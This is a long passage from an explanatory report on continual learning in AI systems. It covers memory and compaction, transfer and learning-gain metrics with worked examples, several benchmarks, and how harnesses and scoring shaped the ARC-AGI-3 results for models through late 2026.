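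Compaction replaces a long history with a shorter summary, which makes room but can discard something important. Suppose the system in the shop compacts its history after the second correction. At that point the number in the code could still be the item's place in the conversation, and the summary records this as the rule and drops the examples. The third correction, F1, shows that the summary is wrong. But without P1 and L2 to compare with F1, the model can't determine whether the number counts vowels or is always 1. It could have worked out the answer from the full history.

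Zhoubian and colleagues warn that memory designs can lose detail through compression and can permanently lose entries through deletion. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* found in its July 2026 tests that compressing the context made the system more efficient but did not help it learn new tasks.

In-context adaptation could still count as learning despite these losses. People also forget most of the examples from which they learned a rule, and they sometimes remember the wrong rule. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* shows that a system with a fixed-size summary can discard a great deal and still adapt for a long time. But given these losses, a longer context alone won't make learning within it lifelong.

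The remaining difficulty is carrying a lesson from one context to another. Lampinen observes in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that a language model can often learn a new task well from its context, but that no universal recipe exists for using that knowledge elsewhere. A system can write notes, retrieve old documents or reuse a compressed form of the model's internal record of a text. Developers can also train the model to answer as it would have done with the context in front of it. Each method helps, but a context window can hold only a limited number of notes and documents, and developers cannot train a model on every conversation it has had. Hou and colleagues add that research on external memory must study what to remove as well as what to write and retrieve, or the store will fill with noise.

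### An artificial boundary

Lampinen says the sharp division between learning in context and learning in the weights is artificial, because it comes from how developers build these systems. By contrast, human memory for particular events can operate within a minute or over much longer periods.

He suggests in the essay that efficient, cumulative learning may require removing two boundaries, one between the present context and the rest of the model's past experience, and one between what comes next in that context and the model's future tasks. In the refund example, a system without these boundaries would use Monday's correction to prepare for Friday's customer as well as for the next message. He bases this suggestion on a comparison with brains, and a machine might learn cumulatively in a quite different way.

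With some newer designs, it is hard to say whether a system is learning in its context or in its weights. Zhoubian and colleagues describe networks that update some of their weights while in use to store a memory of the current text. One of them, Titans, contains a small memory network that changes more when an input is surprising and gradually discards outdated content. But as Meinert and colleagues point out, the evidence for Titans comes from limited tasks such as predicting text and finding information in long documents, and researchers have yet to show that it works in an agent that keeps learning throughout its use.

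## How is learning across changing environments measured?

Researchers measure learning across changing environments by testing a system on the same tasks at several points over time, or by comparing its performance with and without its past experience. Both methods work whether the system learns through its weights, its notes or its context. But a test can overstate a system's ability by giving it help it would not have in real use, and success on several separate tests may not mean that a single system learns well overall.

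### Scores after every stage

The usual starting point is a table of scores. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* uses a version in which a system trains on K tasks in a fixed order, one per stage. After each stage, the system is tested on all K tasks, including those it has not trained on yet. Suppose an assistant learns to handle refunds, then exchanges, then invoices, and gets these scores out of 100.

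| | Refunds (task 1) | Exchanges (task 2) | Invoices (task 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| After stage 1 | 80 | 30 | 20 |
| After stage 2 | 60 | 85 | 35 |
| After stage 3 | 50 | 70 | 90 |

Let R(i, k) be the score on task k after stage i, where stage 0 means before any training. Backward transfer is the average change in the earlier tasks between the end of their own training and the end of the whole series:

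backward transfer = Σ [R(K, k) − R(k, k)] ÷ (K − 1), summed over k = 1 to K − 1.

The score on refunds fell from 80 to 50, and the score on exchanges fell from 85 to 70. These changes of −30 and −15 average −22.5, so the later training considerably worsened performance on these tasks.

Forward transfer compares the score on a task just before its own training with the score before any training at all:

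forward transfer = Σ [R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k)] ÷ (K − 1), summed over k = 2 to K.

Just before training on exchanges, the assistant scored 30 on them, 10 points above its starting level. It scored 35 on invoices just before training on those, a gain of 15 points. The average gain is 12.5 points, so training on the earlier tasks modestly improved its performance on the later ones.

Neither figure measures how well the assistant learned each task. A model that learned nothing from its training would score 20 throughout, so its backward transfer would be zero. That looks better than the assistant's −22.5, although the assistant finished with an average score of 70. The table can also miss drops in performance between tests, because it only includes results from the end of each stage. Meinert and colleagues point to research on the "stability gap", in which performance on old tasks falls sharply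 when new training starts and then partly recovers. Customers who contacted the assistant during such a drop would notice it.

A head start is also different from faster learning. On ImageNet, Dohare and colleagues' network eventually learned new pairs of categories much faster than a fresh network did. This formula would register little or none of this improvement, because the researchers reset the network's output units before each task, so it began each one by guessing. To detect faster learning, testers have to compare scores throughout training with those of a system that never saw the earlier tasks.

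### When forgetting does no harm

Negative backward transfer is not always a fault. When the firm's refund limit rises, a good assistant should start to fail a test of the old rule. In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026) argue that research on continual learning has too often treated retaining everything as the goal. They prefer to judge a learner by its average lifelong error, a measure that Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2025. It averages the learner's expected error on each new observation over its whole life, so old skills count only if they are still needed.

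One comparison uses two extreme learners that make the same number of updates. One trains on a mixture of all the data it has seen. The other resets its weights whenever the task changes and trains only on current data. The learner that keeps all its data often starts a new task with an advantage, but if the old data conflict with the new, it settles at a higher error than the learner that resets.

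Suppose that after a change in the firm's rules, an assistant trained on all its past data gets 30% of cases wrong on the first day and 12% on each later day. An assistant that starts afresh gets 60% wrong on the first day and 5% on each later day. After five days, the first assistant has a slightly lower average error, 15.6% against 16%. After ten days, its average error is higher, 13.8% against 10.5%. Lanzillota and colleagues call the point where the two averages cross the critical task duration.

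So full retention is a good target if the old conditions may well return, but not if they are permanently gone. The analysis assumes that the learner knows when each task ends, which a real assistant often would not know. Lanzillota and colleagues also accept that retention is still the right standard when memory matters for reasons other than current performance.

### Learning gain

A table of stages suits a system that trains on a few distinct tasks. It is harder to apply to an agent that does many similar jobs in a row, because the jobs vary in difficulty. If the assistant's scores rise during the week, that may be because the later customers had easier problems.

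*Continual Learning Bench* runs the same system on the same jobs with its experience of earlier jobs (the stateful run) and without it (the stateless run). The learning gain on a job is the stateful reward minus the stateless reward. A hard job lowers both rewards, so the difference should reflect only the effect of experience.

Different jobs have different scales of reward, so the benchmark also divides the gain by the system's headroom, the most it could have gained:

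normalised gain = (average stateful reward − average stateless reward) ÷ (maximum reward − average stateless reward).

Suppose the maximum score is 1. One system averages 0.40 without its experience and 0.55 with it, a gain of 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25% of its headroom. Another rises from 0.80 to 0.82, a gain of 0.02 out of a possible 0.20, or 10%. A firm that needs good work today should choose the system that scores 0.82, although the other makes better use of experience. The benchmark therefore reports reward as well as gain. It measures reward against a fixed baseline, GPT-5.4 without memory, so a system's score does not change when new systems are added to the comparison.

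Normalised gain becomes unreliable near the maximum score. A system that already averages 0.98 can improve by only 0.02, so a lucky improvement of 0.01 counts as a 50% gain. A system can also get a high gain because it does unusually badly without its memory. The researchers repeated most stateful runs five times but ran the stateless version only once per task. They did so because the order of the jobs cannot affect a system that remembers nothing, but a model's answers can still vary by chance.

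The subtraction is informative only if the jobs contain something to learn. *Continual Learning Bench* therefore requires every task to leave room for improvement and to have a hidden structure that its jobs share. General training must not reveal this structure, but a system must be able to work it out from the task's feedback. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure names, in which some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more reward for using fewer. An agent that remembers how the database works should soon need fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

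### Splitting the gain into stability and plasticity

The benchmark calls the periods before and after such a change *variants* of the task, and uses them to divide the normalised gain into two shares. The stability share comes from the first job in each variant, when the system has only older experience to rely on. The plasticity share comes from all the other jobs, when it has also had feedback from the current variant. For either group of jobs,

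share = fraction of all jobs in the group × (group's average stateful reward − group's average stateless reward) ÷ headroom.

Both shares use the headroom for the whole task, so they add up to the normalised gain.

In this example, a task has ten jobs, five in each of two variants, and a system scores 0.40 on every job without its experience. With experience, it still scores 0.40 on job 1, because it has learned nothing yet. It scores 0.30 on job 6, because it applies what it learned in the first variant to the second, where it no longer works. It scores 0.60 on each of the other eight jobs. Its average is 0.55, so its normalised gain is again 25%. The first jobs of the two variants average 0.35, so the stability share is 0.2 × (0.35 − 0.40) ÷ 0.60, or about −1.7%. The plasticity share is 0.8 × (0.60 − 0.40) ÷ 0.60, or about 26.7%. The two shares show that the system learns well within a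 variant but that its earlier learning hurts it when the variant changes, which can't be seen from the 25% total alone.

The names are a little misleading. "Stability" here measures whether old experience helps with something new, which is closer to forward transfer than to remembering an old task. A useful lesson from one variant would probably help throughout the next, but any benefit after the next variant's first job counts as plasticity. The stability group also includes job 1, when no system has any experience, so with only two variants, a single job determines whether the stability share is positive or negative.

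### Two older approaches

Before language-model agents, many of these tests used simulated robots. In *Continual World*, Wołczyk, Zając and colleagues (2021) criticized the field for concentrating too much on forgetting, and designed a benchmark that prioritizes forward transfer. A robot arm learns ten tasks in a row, such as using a hammer, closing a tap and shutting a window, and a longer version repeats the series. According to *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022), the ten tasks were drawn from a set of 50 with the aim that some would help one another much more than others. The arm gets a million steps of practice per task, according to *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and forward transfer measures how far a method outperforms a learner that starts from scratch. This measure can reward faster learning as well as a head start.

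Results on Continual World are not always comparable because papers use different versions of its tasks. The original tasks had faulty reward functions, which a second version fixed. The 2022 paper on modulating masks used the second version, but *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026) used the original. Final scores count successes, not reward, which limits the problem, but the faulty rewards still affect what the arm learns.

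*A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) assesses five systems from a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, started in 2018. The systems searched homes, flew drones, drove cars, explored an open world and played StarCraft II, all in simulation. Because the systems were so different, Baker and colleagues chose five measures that they could calculate from almost any kind of score.

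| Measure | What it compares | Sign of lifelong learning |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | Later scores on a task with the score after first learning it | Difference above 0 |
| Forward transfer | Scores on a new task before and after learning another one | Ratio above 1 |
| Backward transfer | Scores on a known task before and after learning another one | Ratio above 1 |
| Relative performance | The system with an expert that learned only one task | Ratio above 1 |
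| Sample efficiency | How quickly and how far the system and that expert improve | Ratio above 1 |

In the assistant's table, the refund score fell from 80 to 60 during the second stage, so its backward transfer by this method is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75. A ratio makes scores on different scales comparable, but it doesn't show how many points were lost, since a fall from 8 to 6 also gives 0.75.

One of the case studies shows why a single measure is not enough. Two versions of a system learned to recognise household objects. They scored 3.40 and 1.61 for sample efficiency, so both learned more efficiently than the single-task experts. But the more efficient version averaged −20.8 for performance maintenance, while the other averaged −0.4. Although results varied widely between runs, measuring efficiency alone would have missed a serious problem with forgetting.

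Some systems also perform differently depending on how their practice is scheduled. Baker and colleagues found this by giving systems the same amount of practice either in one long block per task or in short, shuffled blocks. They tried to measure how well a system recovers after its performance drops, but did not find a measure that worked.

### How a test can flatter a learner

Many tests signal when one task ends and identify the next. Meinert and colleagues report that the published Continual World experiments do both, and that some methods use the task's identity to select separate output weights for it. Such a system never has to work out which task it is facing. Knowing when a task ends also helps. Elastic weight consolidation, for example, needs this signal to record which weights mattered. In the firm, the assistant may get no notice that the rules have changed and have to infer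 it from refunds that the finance department sends back. But removing these signals from a test makes a low score harder to interpret, because the assistant may have the right skill and fail to recognise that the situation calls for it.

Resets also help. Most simulated worlds return to their starting state after each attempt, so a robot that knocks its hammer off the table finds it back in place. The robot can practise the same moment thousands of times, and it does not have to learn to avoid mistakes that would be permanent in real life. DeepMind's AdA also had resets between its attempts at a task.

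Tuning gives agents a less visible advantage. DQN, a standard method of reinforcement learning, has more than 14 hyperparameters. Researchers usually try many combinations, run each for the agent's entire simulated life, and report the best. An agent in real use cannot repeat its life to find the best step size. Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, therefore allowed tuning on only the first k per cent of an agent's life and then fixed the settings.

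In one experiment, the agent moved a paddle to catch falling objects, and two entries in its input swapped places every 10,000 steps. The researchers tuned the agent on the first 100,000 of its 10 million steps. DQN did well during the tuning period, but then its performance collapsed. The same thing happened when it had to balance a pole on a cart, although that task never changed. In the paddle game, tuning on 1% of the agent's life selected a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning on all of it selected 0.0001, presumably because large steps help early on and cause trouble later. Several methods for preserving plasticity did surprisingly well under the same restriction, so success is still possible with so little tuning. But the right value of k, the percentage of the agent's life used for tuning, depends on the problem, and an agent may do badly after a very short tuning period simply because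 its designers saw too little of the environment.

A strong pretrained model can also make a weak learning method look good. Dziadzio, Yıldız and colleagues (2023) argue in *Infinite dSprites for Disentangled Continual Learning* that methods built on such models perform well mainly because of what the models could already do. They cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, who used a frozen pretrained image model to turn each training picture into a list of numbers. They stored only the average list for each category and assigned each new picture to the category with the nearest average. This beat sophisticated methods that adapt the model's input for each task. The stored averages are a form of memory, so the system did learn new categories, but nearly all of its performance came from pretraining.

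Dziadzio and colleagues built a generator that produces an unlimited number of simple shapes, to make pretraining less useful and the series of tasks longer. All the main types of continual learning method got worse over hundreds of tasks, a decline that would not have been visible in the usual handful. Learning gain partly corrects for pretraining because it subtracts the model's ability without its experience. The scores of 80, 85 and 90 in the assistant's table include that ability.

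### Ten desiderata for a single agent

In October 2026, Meinert and colleagues turned objections like these into a list of ten desirable properties for an agent that learns throughout its life. One sets the conditions of the test, three concern how the system is organised and uses its resources, and six concern its behaviour.

| Type | Property | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Task-free, non-episodic online learning | The agent gets no task labels and no resets, and learns throughout its use |
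| System | Bounded adaptive capacity | It works within fixed limits on storage, model size and computation |
| System | Adaptive hierarchical computation | It uses little computation on easy problems and more on complex ones |
| System | Active sensing | It chooses what to look at and how closely |
| Behaviour | Stability and plasticity | It keeps useful abilities and can still learn and revise |
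| Behaviour | Persistent memory and long-range credit | It recalls old information when needed and traces late results to early actions |
| Behaviour | Reward-independent learning and transfer | It picks up useful knowledge before anything rewards it |
| Behaviour | Predictive world modelling | It predicts the results of its actions and corrects those predictions |
| Behaviour | Outcome trade-offs | It weighs delays, competing goals and rare dangers |
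| Behaviour | Concurrent hierarchical planning | It builds plans from reusable parts and keeps several going at once |

Some of these properties are easy to confuse. An agent may remember that it ate a certain bean and later ran short of water, without working out that the bean caused the shortage. Meinert and colleagues cite experiments by Ni and colleagues in which transformers improved an agent's long-term memory but not its ability to link an outcome to the earlier action that caused it, which is called credit assignment.

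Learning that doesn't depend on reward is hard to observe. The classic evidence comes from experiments reviewed by the psychologist Edward Tolman, in which rats explored a maze without finding any food. Once food was added, they almost immediately did as well as rats that had found food there from the start. They had evidently learned the maze earlier, but researchers could tell only by comparing the two groups.

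Meinert and colleagues call their list of ten properties opinionated and do not offer it as a definition. They think an agent could be a continual learner without having all ten, and that having all ten would not prove it was one. They mention two earlier lists, with five and seven items. They also admit that no single test could establish adaptive hierarchical computation, because neither a network's structure nor its response time shows how it organises its computation.

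Five of the nine authors work at FractalBrain, a London company in this field that may benefit if other researchers adopt its account of what is missing. This is a good reason to look critically at their choice of properties, but it doesn't affect whether their argument about integration is sound.

### One life in a persistent world

Meinert and colleagues also propose a test, a simple grid world that people can play too. The agent sees a square of 25 by 25 cells, some of which contain coloured beans. Its reserves of food and water start at 100 and fall by 0.1 per step. The agent loses reward only when a reserve drops below zero, which takes 1,000 steps if it eats nothing. Two kinds of bean restore food or water. Bitter beans reduce the reward by 10 points. Salty beans add 10 to the food reserve but take 10 from the water reserve ten steps later. Bands of light move across the world, and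 the agent earns up to 1 point per step by staying where the light is brightest.

The world never resets and beans do not grow back, so the agent has to keep moving. In a new region, a familiar kind of bean may have a different colour, and no signal marks the border between regions. A given colour always means the same kind of bean, so what the agent learned in one region can become useful again much later.

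One event can test several abilities together. The agent gains no reward from knowing which beans restore water while its reserves are above zero. If it has learned this anyway, it should recover quickly when its water first runs out, much as Tolman's rats soon found the food. A salty bean is worth eating if the agent has a water bean ready for the delayed water loss. The agent can carry one bean, but the display shows only that it is carrying something, so it must remember which kind it picked up. It must also stop pursuing the light to prepare, then return to it.

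Researchers would separately record how long the agent takes to recover from a shortage, whether it remembers colours it has met before, and how well it learns new ones late in life. They would not combine these measures into one score. As of October 2026, the test was only a proposal, and Meinert and colleagues had not yet compared any agents on it or decided how long a run should last.

### Do separate passes add up?

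The main argument for such a test is that success on separate tests does not show that any one agent has all the abilities. If one agent passes a memory test and another passes a planning test, neither has passed both. Existing tests also leave out different conditions. ARC-AGI-3, for instance, measures how few actions an agent needs in unfamiliar games, but it signals when a new level begins and allows resets.

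There is also evidence that remembering and adapting can conflict. Meinert and colleagues describe an experiment by Wan and colleagues, who changed the reward in one part of a simulated world. Agents with a large store of past experience adapted poorly because the store still contained many outdated examples. When the researchers cleared it, the agents adapted but forgot what they knew about places they had not revisited. Neither kind of agent would therefore do well on tests of both memory and adaptation.

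This doesn't show that integration will be hard for every kind of system. Meinert and colleagues suspect that a large enough language-model agent could pass their test. Separate tests also make failures easier to explain. An agent that runs out of food in the grid world may have forgotten which beans to eat, predicted their effects wrongly, or planned badly, and we can't tell which from its total reward.

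The proposed test also has gaps. It sets no standard measurements for the three system properties and gives only partial evidence about several of the others. The most serious gap is that the effects of the beans never change, so an agent could pass without ever having to give up a belief that used to be true. The firm's assistant must give up such a belief when the refund limit rises. The database task in *Continual Learning Bench* includes this kind of change, though it is much simpler in other ways. Because of these gaps, a pass in the grid world would be another partial result by Meinert and colleagues' own standard.

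They largely accept this. They say that a failure may expose a problem with integration, while a pass supports only the narrower claims behind each measurement. Any run is finite, so it cannot prove that an agent would keep learning indefinitely. Developers may also have trained the agent on thousands of similar worlds beforehand. Keeping the test worlds secret prevents an agent from memorising their maps, but it may still have learned a general strategy before the test. If a large model with fixed weights already had most of the solution, Meinert and colleagues would regard its success as genuine but as weak evidence of continual learning.

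Behaviour alone also would not distinguish a single learner from a set of specialists with a switch between them, like the factory owner's thousand controllers. Meinert and colleagues would allow such a design if it chose between the specialists without outside help and they all shared one budget. They ask developers to disclose the agent's training data and its use of storage and computation, so that others can judge how much it learned during the test.

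A direct comparison would help more than disclosure. Meinert and colleagues concede that their test has no matched agent without the earlier experience, like rats that had never seen the maze. In a simulator, researchers could create one by copying the world at step 5,000, say, and continuing it twice, once with the agent as it is and once with the agent restored to its condition at step 0. The difference in reward would measure how much the agent had gained from learning within a single life. An agent that already knew everything at step 0 would show almost no gain, however well it played.

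## What did the ARC-AGI-3 games show about learning in unfamiliar environments?

By September 2026, a model with fixed weights could work out the rules of an unfamiliar game in ARC-AGI-3 and win it in fewer moves than a typical successful human player. The best models had scored below 1% on this set of games, which come without instructions, in March. The results show fast learning within a single game, but they depended heavily on how much of the game's history the surrounding software kept. The games are also much simpler than most jobs.

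### From static puzzles to games without instructions

The ARC-AGI series began in 2019 alongside Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept this format but required more steps of reasoning, and the average time people took rose from about 30 seconds to about 300. Both versions gave the solver all the necessary information from the start, whereas players of ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, have to discover the rules by acting.

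The designers also wanted tasks that developers' training had not already covered. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) says it believes leading models had trained on large numbers of ARC-like puzzles, intentionally or not. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning described 3 as green and 6 as magenta. These are ARC-AGI's colour codes, but the prompt had mentioned neither the benchmark nor the codes.

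A player of an ARC-AGI-3 game sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player acts through some combination of five keys, an undo key and clicking on a cell. No one explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, and nothing changes until the player acts. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, but rely on basic ideas such as that objects persist and that things can fall or bounce. The first level is easy enough that a player may win it by luck, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. In a game code-named cd82, one key rotates a container, another applies paint, and the player has to work out that the aim is to reproduce a pattern in the top left corner.

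ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and keeps another 55 for its own competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways, so practice on the public set should be of limited help.

To calibrate the games, ARC Prize paid nearly 500 members of the public to play candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once each, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 342 attempts at the public games, and players finished in 145 of them (42%). All ten players finished one game,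 but only two of 14 finished another.

### Scoring by the number of actions

Players need actions both to discover the rules and to carry out a plan. The score is based on how many actions a model takes on its first attempt, compared with people. Only actions that affect the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. The paper's formula for one level is

level score = min(1.15, h ÷ a)²,

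where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the model took.

Suppose four people complete a level in 14, 18, 22 and 30 actions. The baseline is the upper median, here the third lowest number, 22. A model that takes 44 actions scores (22 ÷ 44)² = 0.25, and one that takes 22 scores 1. A model that takes 20 scores (22 ÷ 20)² = 1.21 under this formula, which applies the cap before squaring. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* instead caps the level score at 1.15. The discrepancy makes little difference, because a whole game can't score more than 100%.

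A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. The score is capped at the weighted share of levels completed, so a model that completes only the first four of five levels gets at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 15, or 66.7%. The final result is the plain average over all the games. Because of the squaring, a model can complete many levels and still score low. One that finished every level of every game with twice as many actions as the baseline would score only 25%.

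The baseline was originally the second-best of ten first-time players, according to the technology news site The Decoder. On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize changed it to the median player and raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115%. One reason was luck, since an early choice in at least one level could make it impossible to match the best players. The surviving version of the paper, dated 20 April, uses the median, as do ARC Prize's later analyses.

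The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point, so it can't explain the improvement later in the year. But it makes "better than the human baseline" a weaker claim than it would have been in March. Still, the median covers only people who completed the level, and on a hard level those are likely to be the better players.

### From below 1% to 100%

A model's score depends partly on its harness, the software that supplies its inputs and memory and passes its actions to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. A second version, the provider adapter, uses the model developer's system for preserving hidden reasoning and summarising long histories.

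The table combines the launch scores with later ones from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *Results*, and from other reports. The newest standard-harness scores come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
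| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Skill at the older puzzles did not guarantee success at the games. In November, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. So the games seem to test something that the puzzles don't.

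ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays by two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often noticed what a key did but couldn't turn this into a plan. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had seen the container rotate by its fourth step and had seen the paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two to copy the pattern. Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 played one of them as if it were Breakout, the arcade game in which the player destroys a wall with a bat and ball.

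In one replay, winning a level even hindered learning. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of a game in 37 actions using the mistaken rule that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for this to work, but the second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and the model never recovered from its mistake. ARC Prize reasonably describes carrying lessons from one level to the next as continual learning, although the experience lasts only for one short game.

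### What the two harnesses keep

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the standard harness caused much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and the short notes attached to them, but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold about 42 frames, but a game can run to several hundred.

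OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize later found an even larger effect in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

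With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. The 96.7% came with reasoning effort set to "none". If that setting leaves no hidden reasoning to preserve, most of the improvement at that setting must come from better access to the game's history. This is only an inference, because ARC Prize did not test the adapter's two features separately.

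Both the model and the harness made a large difference to the scores. With the same standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. With OpenAI's improved settings, Sol reached only 38.3%, even on the easier public games. Constantin (2026) correctly warns that a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% mixes the two harnesses, but the article's title, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far.

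The harness doesn't change a model's weights, so anything the model learns about a game has to be in its context. A model that loses its reasoning after each move may have to work out the same rule repeatedly. The adapter therefore seems to give a fairer comparison with people, who remembered their reasoning from one move to the next.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a common test for all developers, and thinks a future AGI should be able to pass it. The standard harness also tests whether a model can decide what to write down before its reasoning disappears. That skill would matter to a firm whose assistant keeps only its notes overnight. But a model can be bad at taking notes and still be good at discovering rules, so the lower score is a poor measure of learning alone.

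Some harnesses do more than preserve a model's own work. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July) describes one that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored 99%, and GPT-5.6 models scored 95%. However, the games were public, and when a game went badly, it was retried with a stronger model or setting and the better score counted.

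It is hard to know how much such a harness would help elsewhere. Before the launch, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but left it at 0% on another. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that scores achieved with harnesses designed for these games partly measure the designers' intelligence. This objection applies less to the provider adapter, which preserves information but supplies no strategy for playing.

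### Astra's shorthand and its cost

Astra kept notes in a compact notation that it made up as it played. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for adjusting the parts with colour codes 8 and 10 in the right order. In another it wrote "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record that the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense.

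Notes like these can save actions, because a player who has the rules right can predict the result of a move without trying it. In a separate test, Astra could run code. For a maze game, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat, for patrols that moved, and for checking its predictions against what it saw. Opus 4.7 had needed this kind of check when it misunderstood what a click did. The human players had no such tools, so this test's results aren't comparable with theirs.

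The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, welcomed these explicit models of the game. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that no one yet knew how robust the ability was, which he considered the key question. He expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

Astra used actions efficiently but was expensive to run. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid people roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. If they finished 42% of their games, as on the public set, that comes to about $35 per finished game, or about a tenth of Astra's cost per game. The hidden games are harder, so the real gap would be somewhat smaller.

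ARC Prize also compares the cost with that of the electricity a human brain would use, which it estimates at less than a tenth of a cent per game. This comparison is less useful because the price of a commercial model has to cover much more than electricity.

### An expectation that failed

With the adapter and the maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This contradicted ARC Prize's expectation before the launch that people would remain more efficient than models, and that even a model that could finish a game might need far more exploration than a person. ARC Prize now describes the pattern as closer to all or nothing. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

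This is strong evidence that a model with fixed weights can learn from its own experience in an unfamiliar situation. It also weakens the complaint that models always need many more attempts than people, at least in games like these. However, the action count leaves out any earlier experience.

It is less clear that Astra learned faster than people. The count includes both exploration and execution, so a model that took as long as people to discover the rules could still win by planning better afterwards. Researchers could separate the two by using the replays to record when each player first acted on the correct rule. Astra could also think between moves for as long as its settings allowed, whereas people had about 20 minutes per game.

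### Could targeted training explain the scores?

ARC-AGI-3 is harder to solve by memorisation than most tests, because developers can't train directly on games they have never seen and the designers tried to make every game different. To check this, the designers asked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

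But a developer could create thousands of similar games and train a model on those. When Opus 5 set its record in July, The Decoder noted that Anthropic had not explained the improvement and called targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible causes. Scores began to climb within months of the benchmark's release, which is consistent with such training. But models were also improving at many other things then, and neither fact shows what any developer did.

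Even if developers trained Astra for the test, its score would not come from recall alone. Such training could teach a model to try each key once, look for a target, and expect a new complication on every level, but the model would still have to work out what the keys do in a hidden game. Targeted training would, however, limit what we can conclude from the score. It would show that Astra can quickly learn new grid games, but not that it can learn new things in general. DeepMind's AdA similarly adapted to new tasks but failed at a kind of problem that had been rare in its training.

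Games in a very different format would be a better test of that. OpenAI mentions one modest piece of evidence: GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. But the game is a sequel, so Sol may already have known much of what it needed.

ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, and it repeated this when Astra came close to one. It describes the games as tightly bounded, with fixed goals and deterministic rules, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Players can undo moves or restart a level, and they can trust a rule after seeing it work a few times. In the firm, by contrast, two managers might answer the same refund request differently, and success may not be obvious for weeks.

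Purpose-built systems have also done well, which suggests that a good score doesn't require broad intelligence. According to Faisal, the winner of ARC Prize's 2026 competition for open-source programs scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's score with the standard harness, although the competition uses a different hidden set of games.

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Its target is the "invention gap", tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones. That would address one limit of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but not necessarily their short length. A player can finish most of them in a few minutes, so they provide little evidence of whether a system can still use what it learned a week later.

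## Do current AI systems get better with practice?

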